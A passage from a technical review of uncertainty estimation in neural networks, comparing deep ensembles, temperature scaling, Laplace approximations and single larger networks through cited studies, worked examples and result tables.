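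Rahaman and Thiéry (2021) made a similar comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* and also favour calibrating the pooled prediction over calibrating each member. With a single shared temperature, an evaluator can either divide every member's logits by it and then average the predictions, or average first and rescale the log of the result. Only the second guarantees that the predicted class stays the same. Rahaman and Thiéry found that the two perform about equally well, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found the same with one random seed on each of four tasks. The order matters less than choosing the temperature by scoring the averaged prediction.

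Data augmentation can make the under-confidence worse. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen et al., 2021) reports this problem. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels, which lowers the network's confidence. Averaging several such networks lowers it again, and the ensemble can end up less calibrated than its members.

Augmentation at test time can have the same effect. Ashukha and colleagues gave each member of an ImageNet ensemble a different random crop of the test image. For larger ensembles, this improved accuracy but worsened the NLL without temperature scaling. With 50 networks, the error fell from 20.6% to 19.4%, and the NLL at the best temperature improved from 0.788 to 0.739. Milder crops did not harm calibration.

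Averaging predictions over random crops also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A single network averaged over 50 random crops had a calibrated NLL of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten independent networks that each saw only the central crop. Fifty Laplace samples with random crops scored 0.809. Using random crops for the Laplace approximation but not for the single network would have credited the Laplace approximation with an improvement that came entirely from the crops.

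### Tuning the whole ensemble

Most people choose the weight decay and the stopping time that suit one network, and then train every member that way. The best settings for an ensemble can be different, because

loss of the ensemble = average loss of the members − disagreement term

The disagreement term is never negative for the usual losses. Settings that make each member slightly worse can therefore improve the ensemble if they increase the disagreement enough. Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured the size of this effect on photographs (CIFAR-10), graphs of chemical compounds (NCI1), a table of forest data (Covertype) and news articles (AG News). They used four ensemble members for the first two datasets and eight for the others.

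They first chose the weight decay by the validation NLL, either of single networks or of the whole ensemble. The table gives the ensemble's test results, with the single-network choice first in each pair:

| Task | Error | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.09%, 4.12% | 0.129, 0.127 | 0.9%, 0.6% |
| NCI1 | 19.22%, 18.47% | 0.443, 0.435 | 3.4%, 3.4% |
| Covertype | 3.31%, 3.16% | 0.084, 0.083 | 0.1%, 0.4% |
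| AG News | 7.55%, 7.55% | 0.232, 0.232 | 2.0%, 2.0% |

On three of the tasks, the best weight decay was lower for the ensemble than for a single network. Using the lower value brought only small gains, and calibration got worse on Covertype. A joint search trains an ensemble for every candidate value, so it takes four or eight times as much computation as a search with one network. A user could reasonably skip it, or try only one or two values slightly below the single-network optimum.

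Temperature scaling made a bigger difference to calibration. With 5% of the training data held out, these are the ensembles' ECEs:

| Task | No scaling | Each member separately | One temperature for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| NCI1 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Covertype | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| AG News | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Calibrating the members separately made the ensemble worse on three of the four tasks, as expected from Wu and Gales's argument. Fitting one temperature for the whole ensemble was at least as good as separate calibration on every task, but on NCI1 it was still worse than no scaling. NCI1 has only 3,288 training graphs, so about 160 were used to fit the temperature.

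The held-out set can also be too small. Fitting one temperature for the ensemble on 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) raised its average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544, and the result varied greatly between seeds. Holding out 20% made the temperature stable but increased the ensemble's error from 4.1% to 4.7%, because the networks had less data to train on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt got their best results mostly by holding out 1% to 5%.

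Joint early stopping gave the clearest benefit. Stopping all the networks when the ensemble's validation NLL stopped improving consistently gave the ensemble a lower error and a lower NLL than stopping each network when its own NLL did. The joint rule trained the members for longer, past the point where their own NLLs began to rise, but averaging their predictions more than offset this. Temperature scaling gave no significant further improvement after joint stopping. Joint stopping also takes little extra computation if the members train in parallel.

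Poor tuning can exaggerate the benefit of ensembling. On CIFAR-10, ensembling four networks trained without weight decay lowered the NLL from 0.447 for a single network to 0.247. With weight decay tuned for one network, ensembling lowered it only from 0.160 to 0.129. A comparison that uses poorly trained networks could therefore show an advantage for ensembles more than six times as large, much of it from compensating for the poor training.

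### Checks for a fair comparison

Five precautions would remove most of these distortions from a comparison between an ensemble and a Laplace approximation:

- Train both on the same examples and tune both on the same held-out examples. The Laplace approximation uses the held-out set for λ and perhaps the noise variance, and the ensemble uses it for its temperature, so the set must be large enough for all of these.
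- Fit a temperature for every method, including the single network, by minimising the NLL of the final averaged prediction. Reporting the unscaled scores as well shows how each method behaves for a user who has no held-out labels.
- Spend similar effort on tuning each method. Ashukha and colleagues found that the best noise scale for their Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.022 to 0.213 across network designs, so a value copied from another paper could be wrong by a factor of ten. An ensemble with default weight decay and separately stopped members is not fully tuned either.
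- Repeat the experiment with several seeds, for the ensemble as well. Fitting a Laplace approximation to each member in turn takes no extra training and shows how much its scores vary.
- Report ordinary and shifted data separately, and keep the temperature and λ from the ordinary data for both. Users rarely have labels for shifted data, so they could not refit either setting on it. The DEE scores above come from ordinary data only, so they say nothing about which method degrades more gracefully.

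## Does an ensemble offer more than one larger network?

Most of the comparisons so far are between an ensemble and one of its own members, which usually has about a fifth of the ensemble's weights. Someone with the resources to train and store five networks could use them for one larger network instead, and the ensemble's lead over a single member doesn't show which option is better.

### A single network of equal accuracy

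Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They used 137 networks of 32 designs trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 networks trained on ImageNet, most of them from earlier studies. To form ensembles, they trained ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each. The tests covered ordinary images and several kinds of shifted ones, including new photographs collected in the same way as the original test sets, corrupted images, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 with pictures from ImageNet.

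Earlier work had found that a single network's accuracy on shifted images is almost a fixed function of its accuracy on ordinary ones. If you plot one against the other, the networks fall close to a straight line. A model is "effectively robust" if it does better on shifted images than the line predicts. The ensembles did not. Four models of roughly equal accuracy show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CINIC-10 |
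|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of VGG-11 networks | 93.4% | 67.9% |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNet networks | 93.7% | 69.1% |
| One WideResNet-18-2 | 93.9% | 68.6% |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 68.8% |

All four lose about 25 percentage points. This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles perform best on shifted data, because an ensemble beats its own members on both kinds of image and so sits further along the same line. Ensembles that mixed different designs also followed the line, as did MC dropout.

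The results for NLL and Brier score were similar, but the evidence on calibration is weaker. ECE on ordinary images hardly predicted ECE on shifted ones, and on one shifted set the ensembles had better ECE than single networks with the same ECE on ordinary images. For ImageNet, a related calibration measure on ordinary images explained only about 11% of the variation on shifted images, so there was hardly a linear trend to compare the ensembles with.

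### What disagreement adds

Abe and colleagues also checked whether members disagree more on shifted images because the images are unfamiliar. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction by U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k², which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble it splits into two parts:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m U(p_m) + V

V is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. For the tumour scan from the section on ensembles, the total uncertainty of 0.42 is the sum of the members' average uncertainty, 0.316, and V, 0.104.

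As expected, V was higher on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared only images with the same average member uncertainty, V usually differed by only a few per cent between ordinary and shifted images. A few heavy corruptions were exceptions for some designs, though not consistently. So the members disagreed more on shifted images mainly because each was less sure. By contrast, the variance of a Gaussian process on a toy problem was higher on unfamiliar inputs even at equal noise levels, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be.

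All of these shifted images belonged to the training classes. The study therefore does not settle whether disagreement helps to detect unfamiliar classes.

V also equals, by algebra, the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on the average member's. If the scan does show a tumour, the members' Brier scores average 0.284 and the ensemble's is 0.18, a difference of 0.104, and the difference is the same if there is no tumour. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps. Abe and colleagues asked whether a bigger network helps on the same images.

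An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4 both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a new CIFAR-10 test set. Their per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. Some correlation is expected, because any better model has room to improve on images that the small network gets badly wrong. The stronger evidence is that the ensemble and the large network were as similar as two ensembles, or two large networks, of matching performance.

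The larger network matched the ensemble in performance but not in size. If it is four times as wide as a ResNet-18, it has roughly 16 times as many weights, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width. The ensemble has only four times as many weights as a ResNet-18.

### Why forcing members to disagree can hurt

An ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a disagreement term, so it is tempting to reward disagreement during training. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, with four different ways of rewarding or penalising disagreement. They trained 574 ensembles, most of them with four members:

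| Members | Rewarding disagreement | Penalising disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 56% of 82 |
| Large networks | Worse in 61% of 134 ensembles | Same or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, the strongest reward lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%, while a mild penalty left it at 71.4%.

Rewarding disagreement can hurt an ensemble of large networks because they are already confident and correct on most inputs. If four members all give the right class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's NLL is 0.010. If two of them disagree by dropping to 0.90, the average falls to 0.945 and the NLL rises to 0.057. The reward could help if it affected only the mistakes, but the test images that will be misclassified can't be identified during training. Most of the images on which disagreement grew were ones that an ordinary ensemble would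 have classified correctly.

Small networks lose less and gain more from a reward for diversity because they make more mistakes and less confident predictions. Regression is an exception for large networks, since an error of +1 in one member can cancel an error of −1 in another, and Abe and colleagues confirmed that large regression ensembles can benefit.

Variety among an ensemble's members does no harm if it doesn't make them worse, but it helps little. The same study built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks. When the members were equally good, mixing designs helped slightly. Choosing stronger members helped far more, even though the strongest networks made nearly identical predictions.

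### An infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect these results in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They study random-feature regressors, which resemble a network with one hidden layer whose first layer stays at its random starting values:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ_i θ_i φ(ω_i, x)

Each φ(ω_i, x) is a feature with random settings ω_i, D is the number of features, and training changes only the output weights θ_i. The regressor is overparameterised when D exceeds the number of training examples N. It can then fit the data exactly in many ways, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

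As D grows without limit, the random choices average out and the regressor approaches a fixed function:

h_∞(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K holds the similarities among the training inputs, and y holds the training targets. The similarity of two inputs is the average product of their feature values.

The theorem states that an infinite ensemble of overparameterised regressors, each of finite width D, makes exactly the same predictions as this single infinitely wide one. Dern and colleagues split the features of a test input into two parts. One part is a linear combination of the training inputs' features and contributes exactly h_∞(x) in every member. The other part differs from member to member, and they argue that its contribution averages to zero.

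With a ridge penalty λ on the weights, which works like weight decay, the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide regressor no longer make identical predictions. The predictions differ by at most a constant times λ, so they stay close when the penalty is small.

The exact equality needs stronger assumptions than the theorem states. Take one training example, x = 1 with y = 1, and features 1 + ωx, where ω is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This meets the stated conditions. For a member with two features, let u₁ and u₂ be the feature values at the training input, each either 1 or 2. Every feature equals 1 at the test input x = 0, so the member predicts

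(u₁ + u₂) / (u₁² + u₂²)

The four equally likely outcomes are 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which average 0.675, while the infinitely wide regressor predicts 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. With ten features per member, the ensemble's average is 0.611. For Gaussian features, the ensemble's average exactly equals the infinitely wide regressor's prediction, because the remainder is independent of the training features and has mean zero. In this example the two are only approximately equal, and they get closer as members get wider. In Dern and colleagues' test with six training points, the average of 10,000 regressors was indistinguishable by eye from the infinitely wide one.

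They also compare an ensemble with a single model that has the same total number of features. Averaging M regressors divides the variance due to the random features by M, and making one regressor M times as wide divides it by roughly M. When ordinary three-layer networks were trained on 12,000 house prices, ensembles and single networks with the same total number of weights had about the same error.

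### Is the variance still epistemic uncertainty?

If the members' average prediction matches that of the infinitely wide regressor, the variance among members is their average squared distance from that regressor's prediction. This variance measures how much the prediction would change if the model were wider, whereas epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure how much the prediction might change with more data.

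The two are closely related if the features are Gaussian. The variance is then

Var h(x) = r²(x) · ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where ‖h_∞‖ measures the size of the wide regressor's function and r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, which grows away from the training inputs. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty just as the Gaussian process does. But the size of the variance depends on the width. With six training points, going from 200 to 400 features changes the divisor from 193 to 393 and halves the variance, although nobody has learned anything new about the data. With ReLU features, even the ranking fails to carry over, and the two variances had clearly different shapes across the inputs.

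In the random-feature setting, each regressor has only one solution once the features are drawn, so training cannot reach different modes. Deep networks instead learn their features, and Fort and colleagues found that different starting weights lead to solutions with quite different predictions. The theorem also covers squared error but not classification. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random features cannot fully explain neural networks, so the theorem makes the 2022 findings plausible but doesn't prove them.

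### Large networks and hidden disagreement

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) found another sign that disagreement depends on model size. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. For each grouping, Kirsch averaged the predictions within each group and measured the mutual information between groups.

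The disagreement between group averages shrank as the groups grew, and the AUROC for detecting house numbers with it slowly fell. The disagreement shrank because averaging cancels differences due to the random seed. Those differences still exist within each group, but they can't be measured from the group averages alone. Part of the loss in AUROC may instead be due to noise, because an estimate from two groups is much noisier than one from 24.

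Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself act as an ensemble of smaller ones. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree, fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly, so the lower disagreement did not make the ranking worse. But a fixed threshold on mutual information would fail if a user replaced the networks with wider ones.

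Kirsch looked for hidden ensemble members in one wide network by learning which weights to keep for each of ten sub-networks. The sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. But their averaged prediction was worse than the original network's at detecting unfamiliar images. Kirsch acknowledges that these results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it.

### Members that agree because of their design

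Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as the roads in a traffic network, by repeatedly combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. They measured the gain as exp(NLL of one network − NLL of the ensemble), the factor by which the ensemble raises the likelihood of a typical test answer. The gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, with a best case of about 14%. Ensembles in computer vision have shown gains of about 20%.

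Ensembling gained little under distribution shift. Vieira and colleagues trained on items with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested on items with tightly connected ones. Errors grew a lot, but the gain from ensembling stayed below 1% on one dataset and below 3% on the other. Ensembles of ten networks gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

The worst failure was on traffic speeds, where a constant guess fitted to the training data had a better NLL than the ensemble:

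| Method | NLL | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Five-member ensemble | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

Each network predicted too little noise, and the members' predictions differed too little to make up for it. Elsewhere, the gains came mostly from a slightly better average prediction. On two of the three regression datasets examined, replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one randomly chosen member left the NLL almost unchanged.

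Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement to smoothness. Suppose three items form a chain, with known values of 0 and 1 at the ends. If every member fits the ends exactly and predicts 0.5 + d in the middle, the sum of squared differences between neighbours is

(0.5 + d)² + (0.5 − d)² = 0.5 + 2d²

If this sum averages 0.6 across members, the variance of d is at most 0.05. Their theorem extends the argument to whole graphs and shows that members can disagree strongly only if their predictions change sharply between neighbours or some items are poorly connected to the training data. Combining neighbours' features tends to make predictions smooth, but the theorem takes the smoothness of the trained networks as given.

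Weight-sharing ensembles save computation by giving up some of the members' independence. Wen, Tran and Ba proposed one of the best known in *BatchEnsemble* (2020). Its members share one weight matrix W per layer, and each member rescales the rows and columns:

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and r_m and s_m are short vectors belonging to member m. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 weights, while BatchEnsemble with four members needs about 266,000.

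Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested what this saving gives up in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | NLL, heaviest corruption | Mutual information on house numbers | AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 2.55 | None | 0.893 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 2.36 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
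| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 2.05 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 1.68 | 0.277 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble scored about the same as a single network, and its members hardly disagreed even on images of house numbers. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, four members had nearly identical weights and gave nearly identical predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues trained for 75 epochs, while the original BatchEnsemble experiments used wider networks and 250 to 375 epochs, so longer training might make the members differ more.

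The result also may not hold outside images. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble's uncertainty estimates are comparable to a deep ensemble's on tabular and time-series data. It suggests that convolutional networks make it hard for ensemble members to differ because they already reuse weights across an image. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network in the digit test had no convolutions.

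Benchmarks still include ensembles whose members share weights. *probly* (2026) tests a ten-member BatchEnsemble and a ten-member sub-ensemble, in which the members share everything except the last layer. Like a last-layer Laplace approximation, a sub-ensemble misses uncertainty about the features, because all its members use the same ones.

### Reasons to prefer an ensemble anyway

The larger network may not exist, or may be hard to train. Abe and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2022 paper and still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network. Lobacheva and colleagues found in experiments that an ensemble of several medium-sized networks can beat one large network with the same total number of weights. Even the largest network someone can train will usually improve if they train a second copy and average the predictions, although the benefit shrinks as the members become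 more alike.

Ensemble members can also train in parallel without exchanging information, so five processors can train five members in the time one processor takes to train one. This does not reduce the total computation for training, or the memory and computation needed for predictions.

A third reason is that a single network provides no disagreement signal. It still provides the entropy of its own prediction, and the results from 2022 suggest that disagreement adds little to this entropy on shifted images of familiar classes. The case for ensembles is stronger on unfamiliar classes. In Kirsch's CIFAR-10 experiment, hiding the disagreement reduced the AUROC on house numbers by an amount that Kirsch considers large enough to separate the best methods from simple confidence scores. But that experiment did not include a larger single network of equal accuracy. A Laplace approximation could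 also give a larger network a similar signal without further training, and neither Abe and colleagues nor Dern and colleagues tested that combination.

Good epistemic uncertainty clearly improves results on some tasks. On the traffic data, the Gaussian process was more uncertain on roads far from the training data, and its NLL was far better than that of any network. The ensemble could have benefited in the same way, but its members did not disagree enough. Choosing which examples to label next depends even more directly on epistemic uncertainty, and Abe and colleagues advise caution about using ensembles to make that choice. These studies did not test whether an ensemble chooses better examples than a larger network of equal accuracy.

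## Does it help to put a Laplace approximation around every ensemble member?

A deep ensemble ignores the width of each mode, and a Laplace approximation ignores all the modes but one, so it is natural to combine them. The user fits a Laplace approximation to each of the M members and treats the result as one approximate posterior:

p(w|D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m N(w; w_m, Σ_m)

Putting a Laplace approximation around every ensemble member gives a mixture of M Gaussians, each centred on one member's weights w_m with covariance Σ_m. If every covariance shrinks to zero, the mixture becomes the plain ensemble. The mixture can therefore do worse than the plain ensemble only if its Gaussians are too wide.

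### A wider margin of error when data are scarce

In regression, the Gaussians add a term to the epistemic variance:

(1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ\*)² + (1/M) Σ_m s_m²

The first term is the usual disagreement between members, and s_m² is the variance of member m's mean prediction under its Gaussian. Hoffmann and Elster tested this with a Gaussian over each member's last layer. They fitted its width with a variational formula instead of the curvature, but the mixture has the same form.

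On a simulated curve with 200 noisy training examples, the 95% intervals of a plain ten-member ensemble contained the true curve at fewer than 60% of the test points. With a Laplace approximation around each member, the intervals contained it at every test point, which is slightly too cautious.

The Gaussians had more effect when there was less data. For five networks trained on 437 measurements of chemical toxicity, they raised the epistemic variance from 3.0% to 8.8% of the noise variance. For networks trained on 463,715 songs, the epistemic variance stayed at 2.4%. On all four real datasets, the intervals for new observations contained the same share of true values with and without the Gaussians, so the evidence that the extra width was an improvement comes only from the simulations.

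### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) make the case for classification in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They fit a last-layer Laplace approximation with KFAC curvature to each member, apply the probit formula, and average the resulting probabilities. The method needs no further training. With five CIFAR-10 networks, fitting and tuning the Gaussians took 156 seconds. Predicting the whole test set took 4.0 seconds, compared with 3.8 for the plain ensemble, and memory use rose from 55 MB to 58 MB.

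They also extended the guarantee about inputs far from the data, which Kristiadi and colleagues had proved only for two classes. For a ReLU network without bias terms, and under the multiclass probit formula, the confidence in the predicted class c eventually stays below

1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠c} exp(−(b_i + b_c))), where b_i = ‖w_i‖ / √((π/8)·v_i)

The w_i are the last-layer weights for class i, and v_i is their smallest variance in any direction under the Gaussian. With ten classes, the limit is 0.45 if every b is 1, and 0.98 if every b is 3. The mixture's limit is the average of its members' limits, so adding members does not strengthen the guarantee. The guarantee comes from the Gaussians, and a plain ensemble has no such limit.

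In the tests on unfamiliar images, all the networks had learned CIFAR-10. These are the AUROCs, with the mean confidence on ordinary images in the last column:

| Method | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 | Confidence, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.917 | 0.943 | 0.900 | 97.2% |
| Laplace, one network | 0.936 | 0.954 | 0.908 | 94.1% |
| Five-member ensemble | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.913 | 96.1% |
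| Laplace around each of five members | 0.962 | 0.969 | 0.920 | 93.8% |

The mixture was best on all three sets, beating the plain ensemble by just under 0.01. It also had the best NLL and ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at every severity. On corrupted ImageNet images, with three members, the mixture and the plain ensemble had similar NLLs. The mixture was better calibrated than the ensemble under heavy corruption but worse under light corruption, probably because it was under-confident there.

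The tuning favours this pattern. Eschenhagen and colleagues used one prior precision λ for all the members and chose the smallest value that kept the mixture's average confidence on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images at about 94%. A single network was 94.8% accurate, and five together are normally more accurate. The rule therefore makes the mixture somewhat under-confident on uncorrupted images, which helps when corruption lowers the accuracy. Using test images for tuning also gives the tuned methods a small advantage.

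### MultiSWAG and the value of a better centre

Wilson and Izmailov had already proposed a mixture of this kind, called MultiSWAG, in 2020. It fits each Gaussian with SWAG, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and averages the predictions of 20 samples from each Gaussian. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG clearly beat the plain ensemble when the blur was heavy, but when the blur was light it helped mainly if there were few members.

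Wilson and Izmailov also tested MultiSWA, an ensemble that keeps only the centre of each Gaussian, which is the average of the weights late in training. It too beat the plain ensemble, so part of MultiSWAG's gain comes from better networks at the centres. MultiSWAG is also slow and uses a lot of memory. Eschenhagen and colleagues found that it took 114 seconds and 2,200 MB to make its predictions, while the Laplace mixture took 4 seconds and 58 MB for the same task.

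Seligmann and colleagues built ensembles of each of their Bayesian approximations on the WILDS tasks. On images, these ensembles were only slightly better than plain ones, and on text, ensembling did not help any of the methods. On the animal photographs, Laplace was the best calibrated single-mode method, but the ensemble of Laplace approximations was the most under-confident ensemble.

### A test with up to twenty members

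The most thorough test is by Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They tested two sizes of network on CIFAR-10 and one size each on CIFAR-100, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and QM9 (properties of small molecules). For each of these five settings, they trained 30 networks and used them to form ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20.

They compared five kinds of ensemble member: the ordinary network, the averaged weights without a Gaussian, SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and a refined Laplace approximation. The refined version passes the Gaussian through a normalising flow, a series of learned transformations that lets the distribution take a less regular shape. For the last-layer version, they tried 21 values of λ between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁴ on held-out data.

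The table gives the average rank by log-likelihood, where 1 is the best of the five methods, and the scores on CIFAR-100:

| Members | Rank, plain | Rank, Laplace | NLL, plain | NLL, Laplace | ECE, plain | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 4.4% | 7.7% |

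On images, the Laplace approximation improves a single network, makes almost no difference to two, and harms an ensemble of five or more. With 20 members, the NLLs on CIFAR-100 were 0.755 for the plain ensemble and 0.779 for the Laplace one. The approximation did not harm ensembles on film reviews or molecules. On film reviews, the two kinds of ensemble had the same NLL to three decimal places at every size. On molecules, it gave a small advantage at first, which had disappeared by ten members.

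Any two ensembles of 20 from a pool of 30 share at least ten networks, so the published error bars at that size are too small. This matters little for this comparison, because both methods use the same networks and the gap on images widens steadily from five members to twenty. The image networks had an unusual normalisation layer that suits Bayesian methods, but repeating the experiment with the more common batch normalisation gave the same pattern.

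### Why the advantage disappears

The ECE columns suggest that the ensemble of Laplace approximations is under-confident because it averages calibrated networks. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time and always 98% confident. A Laplace approximation that lowers its confidence to 90% improves the NLL from 0.41 to 0.33. An ensemble of such networks might be right 95% of the time with a confidence of 95%. If the same Laplace approximations lower that confidence to 87%, the NLL worsens from 0.20 to 0.23.

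Jordahn and colleagues tried three changes to the mixtures, and none of them reversed the result for large ensembles:

- They drew more samples from each Gaussian. This rules out the possibility that the mixture lost only because it averaged too few random predictions.
- They fitted the mixture weights to data instead of counting every member equally. If a few badly fitted members had caused the loss, smaller weights for those members should have removed it.
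- They shrank the covariances. Enough shrinking must bring back the plain ensemble's score, so the useful question is whether some intermediate width beats it. If the Gaussians had merely been too wide, one should have.

The last test suggests that averaging around each member adds little once the ensemble is large, even at a suitable width.

Another explanation they consider is that the local approximations are too crude. Their refined Laplace approximation provides some evidence against this. On CIFAR-100, it had a slightly lower NLL than the ordinary version for one network (0.995 against 0.997), but it was clearly worse with 20 members (0.805 against 0.779). The most flexible variant was worse still, at 0.820. On molecules, however, the refined version still beat the plain ensemble at 20 members. But the averaged weights without any Gaussian did even better, which fits Wilson and Izmailov's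 finding about the centres.

These refinements change only the last layer's distribution, so they do not show whether a good approximation over all the weights would help. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) uses sampling instead of a Gaussian. It trains an ensemble and then starts a Monte Carlo sampler from each member, with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Each step takes two gradient computations, for a total of 120,000 per member. The method matches or improves on the predictions of an earlier ensemble of samplers at up to ten times the speed. A 2026 follow-up, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, describes ensembles of this kind as state of the art for Bayesian neural networks. This suggests that the Gaussian shape loses something, but these samplers need far more computation than a post hoc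 baseline.

It is also possible that even a perfect description of the local posterior would not give the best predictions. On CIFAR-10, Seligmann and colleagues found that mixtures were closer than plain ensembles to the reference from long Monte Carlo runs, but the reference itself does badly on corrupted images.

Some of the gains that remain in large ensembles may not come from averaging over the posterior. Even with 20 members, ensembles of networks trained with MC dropout beat plain ensembles on film reviews and molecules. Jordahn and colleagues suggest this is because the tuned dropout rates regularised the networks better during training.

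### Better on unfamiliar inputs, worse on ordinary ones

Jordahn and colleagues found that putting a Gaussian around each ensemble member improved OOD detection. As OOD data, they used house numbers and the other CIFAR dataset for the image networks, financial news for the film-review network, and a second collection of molecules for the molecule network. The improvement agrees with the results of Eschenhagen and colleagues.

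The gain comes with worse probabilities on ordinary data. With 20 members and the smaller CIFAR-10 network, adding the Laplace approximation raised the NLL from 0.139 to 0.146 and the ECE from 0.9% to 1.7%, while accuracy stayed at 95.4%. Someone who expects many unfamiliar inputs could reasonably accept this, but a large plain ensemble is the better choice if the test data will resemble the training data.

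### One Laplace network against several ordinary ones

The same experiments compare a single network with a last-layer Laplace approximation against small plain ensembles, with everything else held equal. These are the NLLs:

| Task | One network | One network with Laplace | Two networks | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 0.222 | 0.208 | 0.175 | 0.151 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.161 | 0.134 |
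| CIFAR-100 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 0.885 | 0.799 |
| Film reviews | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.397 | 0.393 |
| Molecules | −3.091 | −3.126 | −3.268 | −3.331 |

The NLL can be negative for molecules because the outputs are continuous and a probability density can exceed 1. The Laplace approximation gave at most about a third of the improvement that five networks gave, and none on film reviews. Even two ordinary networks beat it in every setting. Ashukha and colleagues likewise found that a sampled Laplace approximation helped less than one extra network.

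The calibration results are more mixed. The single Laplace network had a lower ECE than the five-member ensemble on CIFAR-100 (2.5% against 3.4%) and on molecules (4.7% against 11.6%), but a higher ECE in the other three settings.

Jordahn and colleagues advise using local approximations around each member when memory limits the ensemble to a few networks. With two members, last-layer Laplace approximations take almost no extra memory, but they lowered the NLL by at most 0.011. SWAG lowered it more on the image tasks, for example from 0.161 to 0.136 with the larger CIFAR-10 network. But Eschenhagen and colleagues measured 440 MB for one network with its SWAG Gaussian, enough to store 40 ordinary networks of 11 MB each.

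Averaging each member's weights late in training needs no extra memory at prediction time. With two members, it beat the plain ensemble in four of the five settings, but it took up to 100 more epochs of training per network. It also made the film-review ensemble clearly worse, raising the NLL from 0.397 to 0.458.

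## Which baseline works for large pretrained models?

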